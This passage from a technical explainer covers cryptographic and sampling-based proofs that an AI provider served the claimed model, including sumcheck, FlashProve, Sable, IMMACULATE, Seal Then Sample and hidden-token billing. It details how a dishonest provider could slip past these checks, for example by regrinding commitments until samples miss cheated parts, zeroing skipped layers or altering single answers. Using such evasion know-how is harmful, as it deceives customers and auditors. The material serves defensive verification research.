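Every entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. For example, the top-left entry of C is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, reduces a claim about such a sum to a claim about a single random point.

The provider draws a line through the two numbers from A, a(x) = 1 + x, and another through the two numbers from B, b(x) = 5 + 2x. At x = 0 the lines give 1 and 5, and at x = 1 they give 2 and 7. Multiplying them gives

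g(x) = (1 + x)(5 + 2x) = 5 + 7x + 2x²

and the entry of C is g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. The provider sends the coefficients of g. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) is 19, then picks a random x, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 44. It now has to confirm only that a(3) × b(3) is also 44. Since a(3) = 4 and b(3) = 11, it is.

A provider that falsely claimed 20 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 5 + 8x + 2x². This passes the first check, because 5 + 15 = 20, but gives 47 at x = 3. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random x from an enormous range almost always reveals the false claim.

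Each round halves the number of terms, so longer sums take more rounds, and a sum of 5,120 products takes 13. Sable draws its challenges for this step from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, which keeps the total chance of successful cheating across the 13 rounds below 2⁻¹¹⁹. The verifier first combines the entries of C using random multipliers, much as the vector r did in the earlier test, so it doesn't have to repeat the procedure for every entry.

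At the end, the verifier needs one value from each matrix. The provider supplies the weight matrix's value by opening its commitment. The activations are the previous layer's output, so the verifier treats their value as a new claim about that layer. The proof works backwards in this way from the response to the prompt.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication. A model also computes exponentials in its softmax step, which turns attention scores into proportions, and it uses square roots and smooth curves elsewhere. These take many additions and multiplications to express, so the designer instead lists every permitted input with its correct output in a public table, and the provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

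Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the provider used 2, 2 and 5. The provider reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks an equation between fractions:

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

If the provider had used a 4, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 4), and no set of counts on the right could match it. The verifier tests the equation at one random Z. In a real proof, each entry is an input-output pair, which the software combines into a single number using random multipliers.

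The method becomes unreliable if there are too many lookups. If a false value a appears exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the test does not detect it. Sable needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times its prime p. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most about a billion, each with its own counts.

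### Random challenges without a conversation

All these tests require challenges that the provider can't predict. A live verifier could send each challenge after the provider's previous message, but a Sable proof uses about a million challenges, and nobody else could be sure afterwards that the verifier had chosen them at random. Instead, the provider uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, calculating each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the provider changes an earlier message, the later challenges change too, so it can't fit a false message to a challenge it already knows.

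A dishonest provider can still try many false messages in the hope of a lucky challenge. Its chance of success is at most the soundness error multiplied by the number of hashes it computes. Solberg gives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, so a provider that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would have at most about one chance in nine trillion. This bound assumes that the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. Solberg's figure includes the effect of a puzzle that makes repeated attempts at one step of the proof require more computation.

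The proof can cover a whole reply. The provider reruns the model on the prompt and reply in a single pass, then proves that pass and the choice of each token. The single pass can stand in for the original generation because, with integer arithmetic, the model computes exactly the same logits whether it processes the tokens together (prefill) or one at a time (decode). Ordinary serving software seldom achieves this.

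### From zkLLM to the systems of 2026

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented in 2024, brought zero-knowledge proofs to models with up to 13 billion weights. It took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass of the largest model over 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues. Its proofs are under 200 kilobytes. They rely on elliptic curves, which keep proofs small but require arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long. Much of the later increase in speed comes from using hash-based commitments and numbers of 31 to 64 bits, and the proofs have grown as a result.

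Another approach compresses a large proof by proving that someone has checked it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, applies this recursively, in a design that needs no trusted party to generate secret parameters beforehand. ZK-DeepSeek uses this framework.

In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, the prototype of provable inference it had promised. Anthropic describes it in a technical paper, *FlashProve: Hash-based proofs of LLM inference at 400 billion parameters* (2026). The test model was a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion weights for each token. FlashProve hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

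- One H100 processes about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes.
- Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and lasts for about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model with vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

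The first figure counts every token in the window, including the prompt, and Anthropic measured it with 24 windows at a time. A batch of that size takes nearly four minutes. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different system that shares the Llama model's name, gives FlashProve's time for one 1,024-token prompt as 58.8 seconds, so a customer with a single request would wait about a minute.

On one RTX PRO 6000, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove the computation for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Solberg puts the cost of the first proof at 6.4 US cents. A 4,096-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. The paper reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token. Some of that speedup comes from a newer GPU,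 and Sable, unlike zkLLM, doesn't provide zero knowledge.

Solberg also states that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the surrogate's own serving software. The overhead appears larger for requests that are mostly prompt, judging by the paper's serving tests. The surrogate's software took 1.24 seconds to read a 4,096-token prompt and produce a first token, and the popular engine SGLang took 0.46 seconds with an ordinary 8-bit copy of the model. The proof takes about 75 times as long as the surrogate's software and 200 times as long as SGLang.

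Two other sets of figures are harder to assess. Attestable, a start-up that announced its first large funding round in August 2026, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results from one H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The company names no proof system and offers no soundness analysis, and Xia and colleagues label the source of its figures an unreviewed vendor post. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that Attestable hasn't published its code. VerInf, an earlier system that Anthropic uses as a baseline, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model. That figure isn't independent either, because it comes from the developer of a faster rival.

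The table converts all the proving times to 1,000 tokens. A dash means that the published comparisons give no details.

| System | Model | Proving time per 1,000 tokens | Proof size | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 392 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | One pass through the model |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours | – | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 13 to 19 seconds | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | – |
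| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 9 seconds in batches, 57 seconds alone | 18.8 MB | One greedy token, or every reply token under a looser rule |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 23 seconds | 134.8 MiB | The whole reply, greedy or sampled, and where it ends |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and length of text.

The systems are slow partly because a proof has to account for every intermediate value. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers, far too many to hold in a GPU's memory. It therefore works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates many values instead of storing them. Attention takes up a larger share of the work as the text grows, and accounts for about half of it at 16,384 tokens.

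Providers are unlikely to prove every response, because proofs take so much computation. Proving even one request in 100 with FlashProve would add 70 to 95 per cent to the GPU time for processing the text. Proofs would make more sense for a random sample, which the customer or regulator could choose after the provider had answered.

### One token or the whole reply

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. It shows that the returned token is the one the surrogate scores highest, given everything earlier in the window. The earlier tokens count as input, even if they belong to the reply, so a provider could have another model write the first 199 tokens of a reply and prove only the 200th. Proving that each of the 200 was the surrogate's highest-scoring token would take 200 proofs, totaling about 30 minutes of GPU time and 3.8 gigabytes.

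FlashProve also offers a policy that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to speed. But this policy is looser because it accepts some tokens that aren't the surrogate's first choice. That makes it easier for a substitute model to pass, especially a compressed copy that agrees with the original on most tokens. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

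Solberg's statement is stricter. It has the form

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the full reply, F the surrogate, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r the sampling seed. The reply has to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. Without that condition, every shortened version of a correct reply would also be correct.

The seed is a hash of the commitment, the prompt, the sampling settings and a random value from the customer, so the provider can't choose it freely. The provider could still refuse requests until a customer's random value led to an answer it liked. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals, or withhold the value until the provider has promised to answer.

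Unlike an activation fingerprint, this proof covers the choice of tokens. It passes only if every token in the reply is the one the surrogate would have chosen. When it passes, the customer has the right answer, even if the provider drafted it with a small model.

A strict statement can be awkward for commercial services because the customer must know every token that the model read, including any system prompt. Many providers treat their system prompts as confidential and don't show the model's reasoning. If the provider has added a hidden system prompt, its proof is about a different prompt from the one the customer knows, and the customer should reject it.

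### The gap between the surrogate and the original

A valid proof concerns the surrogate, so if the provider serves the original floating-point model, its outputs will often disagree with the proven ones. In FlashProve's documentation, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the surrogate's first choice at every position. Anthropic's researchers had scored these replies without producing full proofs. The mismatches therefore show that the two ways of running the model are incompatible under a strict rule, not that anyone substituted a model.

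The result isn't surprising, since a single mismatch is enough to fail the strict check. According to Solberg, FlashProve's first choice differs from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4 per cent in another. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have about one chance in 1,100 of matching at every position, if mismatches were independent. The true chance is probably higher, because models predict their own replies more accurately than Wikipedia articles.

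Sable's surrogate differs more from the bf16 model. On Wikipedia text, their top tokens match at 86.3 per cent of positions for Qwen2.5-32B, 82.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 88.7 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even the 4-bit copies in the Token-DiFR experiments matched their originals more often, although those experiments used chat replies and a shared seed. A verifier who replayed the surrogate's output on a bf16 reference would probably flag the surrogate as a heavily compressed model.

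Solberg proposes that the provider serve the surrogate itself, so that the proof covers the text the customer receives. The surrogate is fast enough for this to be practical. Generating one reply at a time, it produced 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for an ordinary 8-bit copy and 21.0 for bf16. When generating 32 replies at once, it reached 79 per cent of the 8-bit copy's speed.

Customers would then get a slightly different model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 per cent higher for the Qwen2.5-32B surrogate than for the bf16 version, but only 0.7 per cent higher for the ordinary 8-bit copy. The two Qwen3 surrogates scored between 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points below their originals on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, so they seem adequate for many uses.

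Surrogates' behaviour can change more than their scores do. On the 1,319 mathematics problems, the surrogate of Qwen3-32B began its answer in a step-by-step style 527 times, compared with 92 times for the bf16 model and 43 for the 8-bit copy. If a provider serves the surrogate, evaluators should test that version, as Ferrara argues for compressed builds.

Solberg estimates that more precise attention arithmetic would close about a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B but increase proving time by 30 to 68 per cent. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to any use of surrogates because they diverge from the floating-point models that providers serve, and proposes a proof for ordinary serving instead.

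### Where the commitment comes from

A proof ties a response to a commitment, but it doesn't show which model the commitment stands for. If a provider loaded the wrong model and published a commitment to it, every later proof would pass. The customer therefore has to get the commitment from a source other than the provider's server.

For an open-weight model this is straightforward, because anyone can download the weights, convert them with the published program and recompute Sable's commitment. Solberg would put the commitment in a public registry, together with a digest of the lookup tables and other constants. The digest is as important as the commitment, because a provider that could choose the tables could change what the model computes without changing its weights.

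However, verifiers of open-weight models may not need a proof. The surrogate's arithmetic is exact, so a verifier with a large enough GPU can run the request again and compare the tokens, which takes far less computation than generating a proof. The proof is more useful when the verifier lacks such a GPU or when many people want to check the same response.

Proofs are more useful for closed models, which customers can't rerun. But a proof for a closed model must also hide the weights, and Sable's proofs don't. Each one reveals the encoded weights at 153 random places in every column of the list. Because the code adds as many values as there were weights, anyone who has collected half the values in a column can solve for the rest. Solberg calculates that collecting that many would take about 19,000 proofs, so a provider that used Sable for a closed model would eventually reveal its weights.

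FlashProve's hiding commitment avoids this, but only for a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, or the 16 million requests that Anthropic reports. After that, the provider has to prepare a new commitment, and customers need some assurance that it covers the same weights as the old one. FlashProve hides only the weights, not the model's architecture.

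With a closed model, the customer usually has to trust the developer about what the commitment contains. Research published in July 2026 found that privately committed weights need not amount to a substantial model. A commitment is still useful if an independent evaluator has tested the model behind it. The evaluator asks for proofs during the tests and records the commitment, and customers later check their own responses against the same commitment. They then know that the evaluated weights produced their responses, but not how the developer made those weights. Infobae lists this use among those Anthropic proposes, along with detecting a compromised server and helping regulators who allow only approved models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

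Sable's soundness also depends on the committed weights staying within their permitted range, because larger values could make the sums exceed the prime. Verifiers of an open model can check the range when they recompute the commitment. A closed model would need a separate range proof for each release.

### What the theorems cover

A mistake in the rules of a proof system can make false claims provable, and it may be hard to notice because honest proofs still pass. Solberg demonstrated this with one of the bounds on Sable's whole-number arithmetic. A forged proof that relied on a value exceeding the prime failed with the bound in place, but passed after Solberg removed the bound from the software.

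Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to reduce this risk. They proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol accepts correct claims, rejects false ones except with tiny probability, and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Customers would normally use a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but tests can't include every forgery an attacker might devise.

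Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they cover what customers need. A correct theorem about one greedily decoded token, for example, could leave most of a reply unchecked.

The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in it could reveal the weights, but is less of a threat to soundness because a sound verifier should reject false proofs whatever program created them. Infobae reports that the time it takes to produce a proof may also leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version.

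Anthropic's repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact, and Ticong notes that the company hasn't announced plans to use it in its commercial Claude services. FlashProve's 1,024-token window is too short for most real conversations, and it works only with mixture-of-experts models. Sable handles longer texts and both mixture-of-experts and dense models, but its security argument has not been machine-checked.

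## Proofs that check a random part of the computation

Full proofs are slow because they account for every intermediate value. A provider can avoid most of that work by proving only a random part of the computation. It first commits to a record of the whole computation. A random process outside the provider's control then picks parts of the record, and the provider opens or proves only those. If the provider cheated on a large share of the computation, even a small sample will probably include a part where it cheated.

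### Commit first, then choose

Suppose the record has 100 parts and the provider knows that the verifier will check parts 12, 47 and 80. The provider can compute those three honestly and invent the other 97. If the verifier chooses which parts to check after the provider has committed to the record, the provider can't replace an invented part without breaking the commitment.

A verifier can send its choice of which parts to check in a live exchange. If the software instead derives that choice from the commitment with the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects only parts it computed honestly.

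*Seal, Then Sample* measured how long this search takes. On GPT-2, a small model, the attacker made 2 of 25 chunks of the computation false. A random sample of ten chunks should catch this 65 per cent of the time. But the attacker could draw a new sample every 12.5 milliseconds, and needed three tries on average, and 16 at worst, to get one that missed both.

There are two ways to prevent this. The first is for the verifier to accept one commitment per request and only then supply a random number, or take one from a public source that neither side controls. The provider must not be able to register several commitments and pick one afterwards. The second way is to take so many samples that even an enormous number of tries would almost certainly fail.

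### The chance of finding a bad part

As with Cankaya's sampled records, k random picks all miss the bad parts with probability (1 − s)^k, where s is the bad share. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A verifier needs 5 samples for a 95 per cent chance of detection if half the parts are bad, 29 if a tenth are, and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. If a check recognises a bad part only with probability d, the number of samples needed is calculated using s·d instead of s, the share of parts that are bad. Sampling without repeats makes detection slightly more likely.

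A random check will usually miss a single bad part among thousands. Full proofs avoid this weakness by encoding the record of the computation with an error-correcting code, which spreads one error across many positions, where a random check is likely to find it. The sampled designs below leave the record unencoded, so they don't have this protection.

Four designs from 2026 randomly sample different parts of the computation. IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, samples requests, and *Seal, Then Sample* proves the computation in randomly chosen groups of layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, follows random paths through the network. FlashProve-Next, by Song, an independent researcher, samples small blocks of the original floating-point arithmetic. It has not been peer-reviewed.

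| Design | Randomly chosen part | What the provider commits to for each response |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | A whole request | The logits behind every token choice |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | A chunk of layers | The values passed between chunks |
| Anchuri and colleagues | A path from an output back to the input | The activation of every neuron |
| Song | A block of arithmetic or a token choice | The inputs and outputs of the blocks |

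### Sampling requests

In IMMACULATE, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. While answering a request, the provider records the logits each time the software makes a discrete choice, such as which token to output or, in a mixture-of-experts model, which weights to use. It sends a commitment to these logits with the answer. The record takes about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof as soon as each answer arrives.

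The proof reruns the response on the full-precision model and forces it to make the same choices, so that one different token can't throw off the rest of the comparison. At every step i, it measures the distance between the committed logits, ℓᵢ, and the recomputed ones, ℓᵢ*. The logit distance distribution is the distribution of these distances:

{ Dis(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*) } over all steps i

For Dis, Guo and colleagues mainly use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the provider's model gives yes 70 per cent and no 30 per cent, and the reference gives 58 and 42, the distance is 0.12. An honest 16-bit run rarely strays that far from the reference. These are the shares of steps with a distance above 0.1:

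| Claimed model | Honest 16-bit run | 8-bit copy | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested |

The auditor flags a response if too many of its steps exceed a set distance. With thresholds meant to flag fewer than one honest response in 100,000, the test caught 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of responses from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the type of question. It caught 42 to 99 per cent of responses from smaller models.

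A low detection rate can be enough because an auditor can send many requests. If a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test detects 1 per cent of the bad responses, about 3,000 audits give a 95 per cent chance of at least one flag. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would reject a provider only if at least four of a day's 3,000 audits raised flags. The cheating provider would fail on about one day in three, and almost certainly within a month.

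The rule relies on a false-positive rate that nobody has observed directly. The experiments covered only thousands of honest responses and flagged none, so Guo and colleagues estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the most extreme honest results. If the true rate were one in 10,000, an honest provider would have about a 9 per cent chance of being rejected over a year of daily audits.

Recording and committing to the logits reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. The prototype produces no cryptographic proof. Instead, it reruns the response at 32 bits inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original GPU run. It therefore relies on a trusted CPU instead of a trusted GPU, although Guo and colleagues advertise auditing without trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the trusted CPU, but they didn't measure how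 much computation this would take.

### Sampling groups of layers

*Seal, Then Sample* divides one pass through the model into chunks, with a boundary after each main step in a layer. The provider commits to the values at every boundary. It then proves the chunk that reads the prompt, the chunk that produces the answer, and a random selection of the chunks in between. Neighbouring chunks share one committed boundary, so the provider can't change the values between one chunk's output and the next chunk's input.

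Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks. In the one run at this size, the prototype proved the two end chunks, which are always included, and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 were bad, the chance of catching it would be 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. A provider that invents the values at one boundary usually makes the chunks on both sides bad, which raises the chance to 3.7 per cent. If half of the 161 were bad, the chance of catching at least one would be about 87.5 per cent. Proving 20 random chunks instead of three would still miss a single bad chunk seven times in eight.

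| Stage of the 70B run | Time | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load the weights and convert them to whole numbers | 2.5 hours | Once per model version |
| Commit to the weights | 2.9 hours | Once per model version |
| Run the whole-number model and record its values | 13.5 hours | For every response |
| Commit to all boundaries and prove five chunks | 21 minutes | For every response |
| Verify the proof | 46 seconds | For every response |

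Running the model took 97 per cent of the time spent on the response, even though the text was limited to eight tokens. Much of that delay came from the prototype running this stage on a single processor thread and storing each weight in 64 bits. Sable's whole-number model generates text about as fast as an ordinary 8-bit copy, so the arithmetic doesn't have to be this slow. The verifier didn't need the weights, and the proof was only 4.3 mebibytes.

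The savings from sampling are clearer on a smaller model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and 47 chunks. Proving everything took 1,256 seconds. Proving the two end chunks and five random ones took 277 seconds, 22 per cent as long, and gave an 11 per cent chance of catching a single bad chunk. For that kind of error, sampling reduces the chance of detection by a larger percentage than it reduces proving time.

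The provider can also combine several requests in one proof, since most of the work depends on the weights and not on the length of the text. Twelve short requests took 182 seconds to prove together, compared with about 99 seconds for one alone. But all twelve share the same random chunks, so they count as one audit. Counting them as twelve would greatly overstate the chance of detection.

TrueOpen, the company behind the system, plans to use it in a commercial network. The published timings come from an insecure test configuration, which derived the random choice from the provider's commitment alone. It also generated the commitment scheme's secret parameters locally, so whoever ran the setup could have learned enough to forge proofs.

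### Following random paths through the network

Anchuri and colleagues avoid proving any arithmetic. The provider puts every neuron's activation in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier picks a random output neuron, j, and asks for its activation, the activations of the neurons that feed into it, and the connecting weights. It then checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and φ is the function that the network applies to the sum. Next, it picks one of those feeding neurons at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input, which it already knows.

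Checking isolated neurons works less well than checking a path. Anchuri and colleagues found that two models' activations usually differ only in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer tends to pass. A path always includes the late layers, and it connects the answer to the prompt.

The method depends on an assumption they call trace separation. A trace, t, is the full list of activations. Suppose the claimed model M and a substitute M̃ answer the same prompt x. If their outputs differ substantially, their traces should almost always differ substantially too:

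Pr[ Δ(M(x), M̃(x)) ≥ δ_out implies Δ(t, t̃) ≥ δ_trace ] ≥ 1 − ε_sep

Here Δ measures distance, the two δ values are thresholds, and ε_sep is the probability of an exception. If a test has probability at most ε_test of missing traces that are far apart, a provider that runs the substitute and submits the resulting trace escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_test.

Experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B supported the assumption. The path test always told models apart when they behaved very differently. Anchuri and colleagues report that proving takes milliseconds, rather than the minutes needed for full cryptographic proofs, but the proofs are moderately larger. The assumption applies only when the outputs are far apart, so it offers no protection against a lightly compressed copy.

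It also doesn't cover a provider that edits the trace. Suppose an output neuron has inputs 3 and 4, with weights 2 and 1, so its correct value is 10. To claim 12, the provider can change the 3 to a 4. The output neuron then passes its check, and only the altered neuron fails. The path visits the altered neuron half the time when the output has two inputs, but only once in 4,096 times when it has 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues tried three kinds of forgery, which all failed, but they acknowledge that cleverer changes to a language model's output could make detection very unlikely. They leave protecting language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. The openings also reveal weights, so the basic protocol doesn't suit closed models.

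### Sampling the original floating-point arithmetic

Song's FlashProve-Next doesn't require a whole-number surrogate. The provider serves the model with its usual software, which records the inputs and outputs of each block of arithmetic. After the response, a separate program commits to the record and proves random selections of blocks and token choices. It picks blocks that require more computation more often. The design is meant to hide the weights, any system prompt and the model's reasoning.

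The proof recalculates each selected block from the inputs the provider recorded and allows for rounding. Storing a number in bf16 can shift it by up to one part in 256, so a correct value of 100.2 might come out as 100. The proof adds up the largest error each operation in the block could cause and rejects any result that is off by more than that total. Every block starts from recorded values, so the allowance doesn't grow from layer to layer.

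The default proof takes 105 samples from each of three pools: computation on the prompt, computation on the generated text, and token choices. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The design derives the samples from the provider's own commitment, so the provider can keep trying new commitments. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ tries:

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

This is below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. With 104 samples, the result would be exactly 2⁻⁴⁰ and leave no room for other errors in the proof. If an outside source supplied the random choice, the provider would have far fewer tries. For that case, Song proposes 51 samples per pool and a weaker target of 2⁻²⁰.

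The guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is bad. Song warns that a provider could therefore skip just under half the computation in a pool, or replace just under half the tokens, and still be accepted. This is correct about the guarantee but understates how much the sampling catches, since a pool that was 49 per cent bad would pass about once in 10³⁰ tries. The practical problem is pools with smaller bad shares. A pool that was 1 per cent bad would pass about a third of the time on the first try, and a provider that tried a trillion commitments could expect to get away with a pool that was about 23 per cent bad. Lowering the guaranteed threshold to 10 per cent would take 691 samples per pool and make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

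A provider might also save work without producing many bad blocks. When Song skipped every other layer of a small model and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped blocks, most of the checks passed, because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. The cheat saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only 0.01 per cent of the computation counted as bad. Song now also counts a block as bad if something is wrong in the few steps that feed it. The paper gives the corrected bad share as 98.7 per cent in one place and as 38 per cent, which is still below the threshold, in another.

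The guarantee does not cover other savings. In long texts, a provider could ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention, and the effect would be no larger than that of rounding. If the provider knew exactly which tokens to ignore, it could save 34 to 55 per cent of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number per attention calculation would reduce the saving to between 19 and 37 per cent.

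The paper combines measurements with designs that Song hasn't yet run in full:

| Model or feature | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 315 samples | Complete proof of a 152-token text, taking 65 minutes on one GPU |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | Complete run of a newer version in 7.5 minutes, with its zero-knowledge argument unfinished |
| Qwen3-4B | Development run with only a few samples |
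| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One component, with the weights visible |
| Long texts | Estimated costs only |

The 65-minute proof took up 150 megabytes, and the provider first needed about an hour to produce a setup proof. Proving this small model's computation therefore takes much longer per token than proving that of the far larger models FlashProve and Sable handle, and nobody has shown that sampling native arithmetic takes less computation for models that large.

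Song checked 392,928 blocks from honest runs of two small models, and all of them stayed within the rounding limits when the software added up long sums at 32 bits. With PyTorch's default setting, which allows some of those sums to be done at 16 bits, both models exceeded the limits while reading prompts. On Qwen3-0.6B, three-quarters of the prompt results from two kinds of matrix product were outside the limits, with errors up to 31 times too large. An honest provider could therefore fail the check because of one software setting. Machine-checked proofs support parts of the security argument, but they assume that the software correctly translates the rules into a proof.

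### Checking the bill for hidden tokens

A customer cannot tell from the visible answer whether the provider has inflated the count of hidden reasoning tokens, so the provider has to supply evidence about those tokens.

As Guo and colleagues describe CoIn, a method from 2025, the provider turns each hidden token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and commits to the embeddings in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes. The customer can then check the number of tokens in the tree against the bill. A provider could fill the tree with meaningless tokens, so CoIn also tests whether the embeddings are relevant to the task. Guo and colleagues object that a provider could use a cheap model to write plausible reasoning that passes this test and still charge the full price.

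IMMACULATE ties the bill to the computation by requiring a proof that the committed choices produce both the answer and the reported number of tokens. Guo and colleagues also argue that a provider that adds fake steps is, in effect, running a different model, so the checks for substitution also cover overbilling. They prove mathematically that a model with fake steps is formally a different one, but they didn't test this in practice, and the result doesn't establish how often the distance test would detect the fake steps. The direct check on the token count seems the stronger part of the argument.

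A provider could add a hidden instruction to reason at length, so a correct token count could still include unnecessary reasoning. FlashProve-Next would prevent the provider from secretly changing such an instruction, because the commitment includes the hidden prompt and the public statement includes the token counts. But it wouldn't stop the provider from committing to that instruction from the start. Guo and colleagues also cite a proposal by Velasco and others to charge by the character, which would remove the incentive to split text into more tokens. Customers would still need evidence of the character count for hidden reasoning.

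### When one altered answer matters

These designs are best suited to catching a provider that wants to save money. It has to cheat on many requests, or on much of each computation, to make the risk worthwhile. *Seal, Then Sample* gives a simple condition for deterrence:

a · p · F > g

Here a is the chance of an audit, p is the chance that the audit catches the cheating, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating. If an audit checks three random chunks of Llama-2-70B and one chunk of the model is bad, the penalty has to be more than 54 times the gain when every response is audited, and more than 537 times when one in ten is. A contract could set a penalty that large if cheating saves the provider a few cents.

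It is much harder to set one for a provider, or an intruder on its servers, that wants to change one medical recommendation or insert one flaw into a program. The gain may be very large, and the change needn't save any computation. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests. Their auditor tests its own requests, so it would never see an answer altered for someone else. The affected customer could ask for a proof, but that might not reveal a single false step. In a 1,000-token answer, one step is 0.1 per cent of the total, while an honest copy of Qwen3-32B exceeded a distance of 0.1 at 0.17 per cent of steps. The provider also draws the sampling seed in their protocol, so it could generate many genuine answers and return the one it preferred.

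Song lists small changes to the output as outside the design's scope. If a provider replaced one token in 500, the 105 sampled token choices would catch it about 19 per cent of the time, and the provider could commit again until the sample missed it. A provider might also exploit the allowance for rounding differences. *Seal, Then Sample* cites work by Zamir, who built networks in which small deviations, each acceptable within its layer, together steer the final result. Those networks were specially constructed, so the attack may not work on ordinary models, but checking each layer within a tolerance doesn't rule it out.

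When a single answer matters, the verifier needs to check the whole computation. *Seal, Then Sample* lets a customer dispute a response and ask the provider to prove every chunk under the commitments it has already made. The provider must have kept the record, and the service needs a rule that treats a refusal as a failure. The full proof took 21 minutes on TinyLlama, and nobody has run it on the 70-billion-weight model.

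## Attestation by trusted hardware

A provider can offer evidence about a whole response, without proving any of the arithmetic, by running the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system can't read or change its contents. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, about the software it has loaded. The customer checks the attestation by verifying signatures and comparing hashes, which requires neither the weights nor a GPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines in this way, and NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs have a matching protected mode.

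### From start-up to a signed report

The process begins with measured boot. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash, h, to a running value, m, in a protected register:

m_new = Hash(m_old ‖ h)

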